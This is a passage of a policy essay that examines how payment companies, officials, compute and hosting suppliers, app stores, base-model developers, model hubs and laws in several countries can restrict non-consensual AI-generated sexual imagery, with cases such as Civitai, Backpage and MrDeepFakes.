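The State Attorneys General (2025) asked each company to describe how, "if at all", it finds and cuts off sellers of deepfake tools and content, and to commit to doing more. They argued that the companies should look for these sellers themselves rather than wait for reports. This would be similar to Visa's old programme against child abuse sites.

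Mastercard told the press that month that it investigates cases it learns of, but the attorneys general had already said that responding to reports was not enough. Their letter set no deadline or penalty, so a company could ignore it with little immediate consequence.

The attorneys general also wrote that they were "glad to see" some payment companies taking action, and cited Civitai's loss of card payments as an example. But Civitai's founder said the processor had objected to explicit AI content in general. So the attorneys general were praising a cut-off that went further than their request, which covered only images made without consent. They may not have known this, or they may have cared more that Civitai had hosted thousands of models of real women.

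### How campaigners get results without any legal power

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) campaigned against Pornhub and later against games on Steam and itch.io, but it cannot fine or regulate anyone. Its lawyers also publicise the Fleites case. In *Visa Must Face Lawsuit from Sex Trafficking Survivor, Judge Rules*, NCOSE acknowledged that the 2022 decision did not find Visa guilty, but hoped it would bring "greater accountability for the financial service industry".

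Letters from campaigners can later help show that a company knew about abuse, even if it disregarded them at the time. Fleites used the early letters about Pornhub to argue that Visa had known about the abuse, and Hsu accepted that part of her argument even though he dismissed her claims in 2025. The attorneys general's letter could serve the same purpose in a future case, because a company that received it would find it hard to deny having been warned about deepfake sellers.

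This may help explain why the campaign against games worked much faster than the early complaints about Pornhub. By 2025, payment companies had seen how ignoring a warning could hurt them. But any such effect is hard to separate from the effect of the games themselves, which few banks would have wanted to defend.

### Officials may persuade, but they may not threaten

The main American case on officials and card networks began with Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Dart wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising website, because some of its advertisements might be for illegal sexual services. Backpage had already won several lawsuits over attempts to criminalize such advertising. In 2015 Dart wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop letting people use their cards to buy advertisements on the site, and both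 companies did so. Backpage then let people advertise for free, but it could not have survived for long without the income.

A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop, ruling that he had used his public office to suppress speech in violation of the First Amendment, according to Justia's *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015). Judge Richard Posner called Visa and Mastercard "victims of government coercion", as quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit stops Cook County sheriff's campaign against adult ads*. Dart had signed the letter as sheriff, and Posner concluded that he meant it to force the companies to act. The judges said Dart would have been within his rights if he had written as a private citizen.

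The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, described Dart's pressure as a prior restraint, which is government suppression of speech before a court has found it unlawful. Many of Backpage's advertisements may well have been illegal, but Dart's demand covered the whole adult section, and he had not proved that all of it was illegal.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 2024 in a case brought by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, while she was New York's chief financial regulator, pressed companies she supervised to stop doing business with it because of its views. All nine justices agreed that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding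 whether the allegations were true. Under the ruling, Vullo could criticise the NRA but could not threaten companies with enforcement to punish its advocacy, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains.

Both decisions restrain the government. They do not require a payment company to serve anyone, and they give a website no claim against a company that dropped it for reasons of its own. Applied to the events of recent years, they would probably lead to these results:

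| Who puts on the pressure | Example | Does the First Amendment forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| An official who threatens the payment company | Sheriff Dart's letter about Backpage | Yes |
| Officials who make a request without a threat | The 47 attorneys general's letter | Probably not |
| A private campaign group | Collective Shout's letter about games | No |
| A card network enforcing its own rules | Mastercard's withdrawal from Pornhub | No |

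The attorneys general's letter is the hardest case. They began by stating their respect for the companies' First Amendment rights, made no threats, and limited their request to images made without consent. A court would probably treat that as persuasion. But they also told the companies that they "must be more aggressive" and warned them about "complicity", and each attorney general can sue. If they used similar language about lawful pornography, their letter would look much more like Dart's.

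A site may also never learn that an official was involved. Backpage could sue because Dart had put his demand in writing. If a regulator makes the same point to a bank privately, the site may see only a notice that its account is closing.

### Does the fair banking order protect adult businesses?

On 7 August 2025, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote their letter, President Trump issued an order that pushed in roughly the opposite direction. The order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), concerned "debanking", the refusal of financial services to customers because of their views or line of business.

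The definition covers a bank or any "other financial services provider" that restricts a customer's access because of political or religious beliefs, or because of a lawful business activity that the provider "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". Visa, Mastercard and Stripe could all count as financial services providers.

But the order's instructions are for the agencies that supervise banks, savings associations and credit unions, and for the Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees loans. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) lists the banking agencies the order probably covers, including the Federal Reserve. They had 120 days to look for institutions with debanking policies, and could fine those that had broken existing law. They also had 180 days, until early February 2026, to remove "reputation risk" from the manuals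 they use to examine banks. Reputation risk is the danger that a client will embarrass the bank, and critics say regulators used it to push banks away from lawful but unpopular businesses.

The order therefore affects the payment system mainly through the acquirers, because they are banks. It does not directly instruct any agency about Visa's or Mastercard's content rules. Its SBA section mentions payment processing, but only where a lender in the SBA's programmes, or one of its subsidiaries, has refused it in breach of the programme's rules.

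According to Sidley's *President Trump Signs “Fair Banking” Executive Order* (2025), federal regulators were already dropping reputation risk before the order, and senators had recently introduced two bills on debanking. Such measures can easily lapse. For example, a federal bank regulator issued a "fair access" rule in the last weeks of Trump's first term, and the Biden administration put it on hold soon afterwards.

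The order does not mention adult businesses, and it is unclear how much it would help them. Suppose an acquirer drops a lawful site that sells AI-generated pornography. If the reason is that customers dispute too many payments, the order gives the site no protection, since that is an ordinary financial risk. If the reason is that the acquirer's directors find pornography distasteful, the site could argue that the acquirer disfavours a lawful business, but it would still have to show that the reason was political. The order calls for "individualized, objective, and risk-based" decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of refusing every adult site, but it also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The site could complain to a regulator, which might not act.

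The acquirer could also reasonably answer that it was worried about a fine, not its reputation, because Mastercard's rules prohibit sales that may damage its brand. Even if bank examiners delete reputation risk from their manuals, Mastercard's rule still makes it a measurable cost for the bank.

The order protects lawful business and the attorneys general's letter concerns images made without consent, so the two do not strictly conflict. But a processor might struggle to follow both if the same site offers lawful pornography and AI models of real women.

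### Should private companies be making these rules?

Civil liberties groups have fought officials who use payment companies to silence people. The EFF supported Backpage, and the ACLU represented the NRA even though it opposes the NRA on many issues. In *Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of NRA in Free Speech Case*, the ACLU welcomed the ruling as a protection against officials who blacklist political groups they dislike. In a 2023 complaint, the ACLU also challenged a private company's rule, Mastercard's policy on adult content.

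Critics of private payment rules have a strong complaint about procedure. A court that bans a publication has to hear its publisher, give reasons and allow an appeal, but the payment companies did none of this for the developers whose games disappeared from itch.io. Payment companies are in principle free to choose their clients. This does little harm when a merchant can easily switch to another provider, but few sites can replace Visa and Mastercard.

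Supporters can answer that the formal procedures failed the victims. Fleites spent years asking MindGeek to remove videos, and her lawsuit against Visa has lasted more than five years. Pornhub removed most of its library ten days after Kristof's column. In 2020, someone in Fleites's position would have had good reason to prefer a fast, crude decision by a card network to a fair hearing in 2026.

That answer is strong, but payment companies do not owe victims a hearing either. The women whose photographs Grok turned into sexual images could not require Visa to investigate X or to explain why Visa took no public action. Payment companies chose to give Pornhub's victims a quick remedy because of the publicity, and a victim whose case attracts none may get no remedy.

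### Testing the argument on Civitai's ban

Civitai's removal of all models of real people in May 2025 poses a problem for both positions. The ban would have covered a LoRA of a television actress made without asking her, a LoRA of a politician made for satirical posters, and a LoRA that a performer made of her own face. Civitai did not name the payment companies that wanted the ban, so none of the three makers could have questioned those companies about it.

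The ban clearly helped the actress, who no longer had to find each LoRA of herself and ask Civitai to remove it, and did not need a lawyer. Her interest in stopping sexual images of herself is much stronger than a hobbyist's interest in sharing a LoRA of her. Supporters are right that a slow procedure would have left the file available during the dispute.

The performer's case is different because she had obviously consented, so removing her LoRA protected nobody. The politician had not consented, but political satire has value, and a sensible rule might allow a model that could be used only for non-sexual images. Civitai could not guarantee that people would use the model only that way after downloading it, so even a careful reviewer might have refused it.

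A fairer procedure need not have been slower for the actress. Civitai could have stopped new downloads by hiding every likeness model on the first day, then told each uploader which company required the rule and given them two weeks to prove consent before deleting the file. Reviewing appeals would also have been manageable. Civitai removed at least 50,000 of these models. If uploaders had appealed against 2 percent of those removals and each appeal had taken 15 minutes, one employee could have handled them in about six weeks (1,000 appeals × 0.25 hours = 250 hours).

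This would have answered most of the complaint about procedure, though it would not have satisfied someone who thinks only a legislature should make such rules. The card networks could require it. Mastercard already makes adult sites pay for a neutral body to settle some disputes about consent, but only when the person depicted asks for removal. It could give the same right to an uploader who has proof of consent but whose file was removed.

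## Can other companies or the law do what payment companies cannot?

A card network has no power over a free LoRA on a site that sells nothing. But a developer trained the base model that the LoRA needs, a hub stores the file, and another website may show the resulting picture to the public. These companies can refuse to take part whether or not anyone pays. Many of them can also see things a bank can't, such as the prompt, the picture or the file. Governments can order them to act, although most laws on sexual deepfakes still concern the images and the people who share them.

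In February 2026 Ding and colleagues published a map of the technology behind AI-made intimate images, drawing on more than a hundred reports, studies and laws. It has 11 kinds of technology in five roles:

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites through which people use them |
| Distribution | Sites where people post the images |
| Discovery | Deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
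| Infrastructure | Model hubs and code-sharing sites; hosting, web-address and sign-in services |
| Payment | Card networks, processors, cryptocurrency |

The map shows where someone could intervene, but not how much intervening would help. Ding and colleagues point out, for example, that nobody seems to have studied which AI models the nudification services run on. A developer that made its next model safer therefore couldn't predict how many of these services it would affect.

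### Suppliers of computing, hosting and apps

OctoML, the computing supplier that dropped Civitai in 2023, could see what Civitai's users were making because it received their prompts and generated the pictures on Amazon's servers. That December, 404 Media reported that OctoML's executives had said some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". Within days OctoML was filtering everything it made for Civitai, and the prompt "woman nude" produced a notice that OctoML had blocked the image.

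The investigation had concerned children and real people, but OctoML's filter blocked sexually explicit images in general, and Civitai warned that it would probably block harmless pictures too. Civitai's own, narrower rule rejected prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual words. It blocked "Taylor Swift nude", but the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities.

OctoML then ended the contract. By that Saturday, Civitai had told users it had found a possible replacement and that explicit images might return "as soon as tomorrow". It has had far more trouble replacing the card processor that left in 2025. Many companies rent out computing power, and a hub can switch between them without its customers having to do anything.

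Nudification websites rely heavily on a few large suppliers. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit of 85 of these sites. Amazon and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages, served 62 of them, and 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. But some of these suppliers are easier to replace than the spam sellers' banks were. For example, a site that loses Google's sign-in can ask for an email address instead. Nobody appears to have tested how quickly these sites could replace Amazon or Cloudflare.

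Apple and Google have more control over phone apps than payment companies do. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. People had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, and Apple and Google took a share of the $117 million the apps earned. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. No payment company has publicly made such a threat. An iPhone owner can't easily install an app that Apple has banned, but can often open the same service in a web browser.

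### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025. It had more than 650,000 users. The site said in a notice that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, and that the resulting loss of data made it impossible to continue. One supplier had shut down a site that campaigners had petitioned against since 2023. But MrDeepFakes had started a week after Reddit banned the main deepfake forum on its site in 2018, so its users might move again.

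In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, two Princeton researchers looked for signs of this by counting weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's adult requests board and two large pornography forums, which they call Websites A and B.

The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the event. For each deepfake section, they combined the same site's other pornographic sections in the proportions that best matched the deepfake section's activity before the event. For example, a mixture of 60 percent of one section's posts and 40 percent of another's might have tracked the deepfake section closely until April. The researchers would then use that mixture to predict the deepfake section's posts from May onwards, and treat the difference between predicted and actual posts as the effect.

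They also repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the event had concerned that one. A rank of 1 in the table means that the deepfake section departed from its prediction more sharply than any ordinary section did:

| Section | Average change in posts a week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 |
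| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 |

The changes in the last two rows could easily be chance. The 4chan result is weaker than it looks, because any one of ten sections has a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April. The growth there is still relevant, because 86 percent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for synthetic sexual images, mostly of private people such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

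The study treats the House of Representatives' passage of the Take It Down Act on 28 April and the closure of MrDeepFakes a week later as one event, so it cannot separate their effects. Civitai also banned models of real people that May, and Website A's figures had begun to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, around the deadline for a new British law.

The researchers conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. That probably explains only part of the growth, because MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Better AI tools are a likely cause of the rest. The synthetic control can't correct for this, because better tools would increase posts in the AI sections and leave ordinary pornography unchanged. Deepfakes kept growing on these forums despite the vote and the closure.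 Whether compulsory removal works is still unknown, because the data end eight months before American platforms had to comply.

### What a developer can change before release

The developer of a base model can act before anyone else has a copy. Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion to see whether acting this early helps. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions, released in 2022, on a loosely checked collection of internet pictures that included pornography and child abuse images. It filtered adult pictures out of the training data for version 2.0 that November. Its report on SDXL, released in July 2023, gave no details about filtering, and Kamachee and colleagues think the company had resumed training on adult pictures.

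They counted the adapted models on Civitai with adult tags and gave the ratio of adult to safe-for-work models. The number of other models in this table follows from that ratio:

| Base model | Adult models | Other models (approximate) | Adult models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 75,700 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 900 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 27,600 | 69 |

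Version 2 had about 200 times fewer adult models than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer models of every other kind. People already had version 1, so they could avoid version 2, and they did so partly because of the filtering. One user called version 2.0 "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". The ratio of adult models to other models is therefore a fairer test of filtering than the number of adult models, and it fell by more than half. Filtering probably did make version 2 less useful for abuse, but people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1.

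A determined user can also teach a filtered model what it lacks, though this takes pictures, skill and computing time. Developers can make that harder with "unlearning", extra training that suppresses an ability. One method withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. A developer can also run a new model on its own servers for a while and address any misuse it finds before releasing the weights. A separate filter that checks finished pictures does little once people run the model on their own computers. Users of Stable Diffusion, for example, could switch its filter off by editing the code.

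Few developers report taking these precautions. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular video models with public weights and wrote to all the developers. Two mentioned filtering sexual content out of their training data, one of them only by email. None mentioned unlearning or a staged release, and none reported testing what its model could do after someone retrained it for sexual content. Alibaba's report on Wan has one sentence on filtering. Among search results for these models on Civitai and an archive of its files, Wan accounted for 62 percent of the adult results and 41 percent of the rest.

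Keeping a model's weights private gives a company more control over how the model is used, but the company still has to exercise that control. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make intimate images of particular people. Grok also runs on its owner's servers, but it produced millions of sexualised images.

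Five of the ten video models have licences that prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. A developer can enforce such a licence when a hub runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can see what the hub offers and may sue. Civitai, for example, dropped Stability AI's core models from its generator in 2025 because of such terms. Since late October 2026, the generator on civitai.red has put an "SFW only" badge on base models whose licences forbid mature content, and on the add-ons that use them, according to Releasebot. But someone who downloads such a model can ignore its licence without the developer finding out.

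Gorwa and Veale are sceptical of licences as a form of moderation, because each developer writes different terms and the model-sharing site has to interpret them. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice and may have been satire. Its staff relied on the licence of the underlying voice software, which banned political use. Hugging Face also lets uploaders require a signed agreement and contact details before a download, but it doesn't verify the details.

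### Screening files before strangers can copy them

A hub that checks a LoRA before publishing it can block the file before anyone downloads it from that hub. Deleting the file later would leave any downloaded copies in place.

Hubs have mostly waited for complaints instead. DeepNude, an early program for undressing women in photographs, appeared in 2019 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub removed copies after users reported them, but Gorwa and Veale still found others there in late 2023. Under Civitai's rules at that time, a human moderator reviewed images made with some models, but only if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person or a minor. In 2024 Civitai introduced a private storage service called Vault, which it advertised as a way to keep access to files after they were deleted from the site.

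Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs scan the names and descriptions of new models for warning signs, train software to flag suspicious ones, and employ people to test what the models produce. A hub could check some files more closely than others, publishing a drawing style at once but holding back anything whose title or sample pictures suggest a real person. If someone trains a LoRA on the hub's own servers rather than at home, the hub also has the photographs used, which are much better evidence than a vague file name.

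Civitai already screens uploads to protect creators from theft. According to Releasebot's copy of its October 2026 changes, the site refuses to publish a file that is already live on another creator's page, and unpublishes copies it finds later. The same method could catch a banned LoRA when someone uploads it again under the name "Test model", if the hub kept a record of the banned file. Hubs that shared these records could also block files banned elsewhere. However, a simple comparison of files would miss a version with a few altered numbers, and anyone can train a replacement.

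Some screening decisions are wrong, but the hub can correct them faster than a bank can. Since October, Civitai has given owners of removed models a direct link to an appeal form, and its staff can open the disputed file.

None of this works on a hub that doesn't want to moderate. Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, launched in 2023, which spreads files across its users' computers so no company can remove them. They expect governments and campaigners to target such hubs through app stores, hosting companies and payment providers. That might drive a hub onto hidden networks such as Tor, which far fewer people know how to use.

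### Laws on images, tools, files and hosts

American law deals mainly with finished images. The Take It Down Act prohibits publishing intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a report, and the FTC enforces this requirement. An actress could use the act against an explicit picture of herself on a hub's pages, but probably not against the LoRA used to make it, because a LoRA isn't an image.

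Ding and colleagues also read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly address technology companies. Even that number is generous. The California and New York laws concern reporting and removing images, and the Texas law mentions AI developers in an exemption. That leaves Tennessee and Arkansas, which Minnesota joined in 2026. These laws differ in what they would cover:

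| Law | Whom it targets | Would it reach a LoRA? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | People who publish images; platforms that receive a report | Probably not |
| Tennessee, 2025 | Anyone who knowingly makes, shares or possesses tools designed to create the banned material | Possibly, if its maker designed it for that |
| Arkansas, 2025 | Providers and developers whose technology someone used for a deepfake, if they lacked reasonable safeguards | Possibly, after someone has misused it |
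| Minnesota, 2026 | Owners of websites, apps and software that people use to nudify pictures | Probably not; Ding and colleagues think it leaves out models |

The difference between design and use matters for a LoRA of an actress in a winter coat. Its maker can say he designed it for ordinary portraits, which would help him under Tennessee's wording. In Arkansas, the question would be whether he had reasonable safeguards, and it is hard to see what safeguards a hobbyist could add to a file that strangers run on their own computers.

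Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began an enforcement programme in March 2025 and later sent formal information notices to 4chan and Website B. The Princeton researchers nevertheless found no evidence that any of the three sites they studied was taking deepfakes down. Civitai announced in July 2025 that it would block British visitors rather than try to meet the Act's requirements, though visitors can easily get round such a block with a VPN. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else for one. This can apply to a person using a LoRA at home, but the police first have to find out about the picture.

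In the European Union, a host becomes liable for illegal content if it knows about a specific item and fails to remove it quickly. Gorwa and Veale point out that this is awkward for models, because a host may need technical tests to confirm a complaint. They propose standard "evidence packs" that would set out what a complainant should supply. A victim could then, for example, give the host the prompts and settings that reproduce her face, so that it can check her complaint.

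Australia has rules that deal directly with model-sharing sites. They define a "model distribution platform" as a service that lets users upload machine-learning models and has supplying such models as one of its purposes. The *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists these platforms separately from AI generators and gives them their own duties.

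After eSafety raised concerns with Hugging Face, the company changed its terms of service for account holders worldwide. Users must now minimise the risk that models they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. eSafety (2025) warned that November that Hugging Face could face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to act on a breach. The company has more reason to fear that penalty than the loss of some card subscriptions. But the new terms don't specifically cover sexual images of adults, so they would not oblige Hugging Face to remove a LoRA of an actress.

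eSafety has also acted against tools. It formally warned a British company that ran two of the world's most visited nudification sites, which people had used on photographs of Australian schoolchildren. By November 2025 Australians could no longer use the company's services. eSafety compares hubs to app stores, because both act as "gatekeepers" for what they distribute.

The definition of a hub is already in dispute. In eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argues that it was not designed to distribute AI models, which are typically several gigabytes, and that it blocks files larger than 100 MiB. This argument is reasonable for base models but weak for LoRAs. A LoRA might add 65,536 numbers to one layer. At two bytes each, these take up 128 KiB, so a 100 MiB file could hold the additions to 800 such layers.

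### Which controls are hardest to get round?

The companies and authorities differ in how fast they can act, what they can reach, how well they can separate abuse from lawful use, and how easily people can do without them:

| Who acts | Speed | Reach | Precision | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Days or weeks | Sites that sell something | Low | Hard for card payments |
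| Computing supplier | Days | Pictures made on its servers | Potentially high, since it sees each one | Easy |
| Hosting supplier | Immediate | A whole website | Low | Often easy, unless the site loses its data |
| App store | Days | Phone apps | Moderate | Hard on an iPhone, but websites still work |
| Base model developer | Before release | Everyone who uses the model | Can limit nudity, but not protect particular people | Easy while older or rival models are available |
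| Model hub | Before publication, if it screens | Files it hosts | High for named people, low for disguised files | Easy for committed users, harder for casual ones |
| Regulator or court | Months or years | Whatever the law covers in that country | Depends on the law | An operator can move or block the country |

Payment companies are still the better choice against a nudification service, which has to keep selling and can find new computers more easily than it can find a new acquirer. For a free LoRA, the hub is in the best position because it holds the file, can often see whom the file depicts, and can act before anyone downloads it.

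Safeguards that developers build into a base model also affect people who never visit a hub, whom the hubs' own rules can't reach. But users can choose a different model. When Stability AI made a model that was worse at nudity, users stayed with the old one. People do move to new models when the pictures or videos are much better, so safeguards in future releases could still matter a great deal, but only if all the best freely available models have them.

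A law could put the same duty on every developer and hub in a country, so that no company would lose users by acting alone. Such a law would have less effect on foreign hubs and on volunteers who run archives anonymously. But the archive that Wang and colleagues studied kept thousands of its files on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face has already changed its rules for one regulator.
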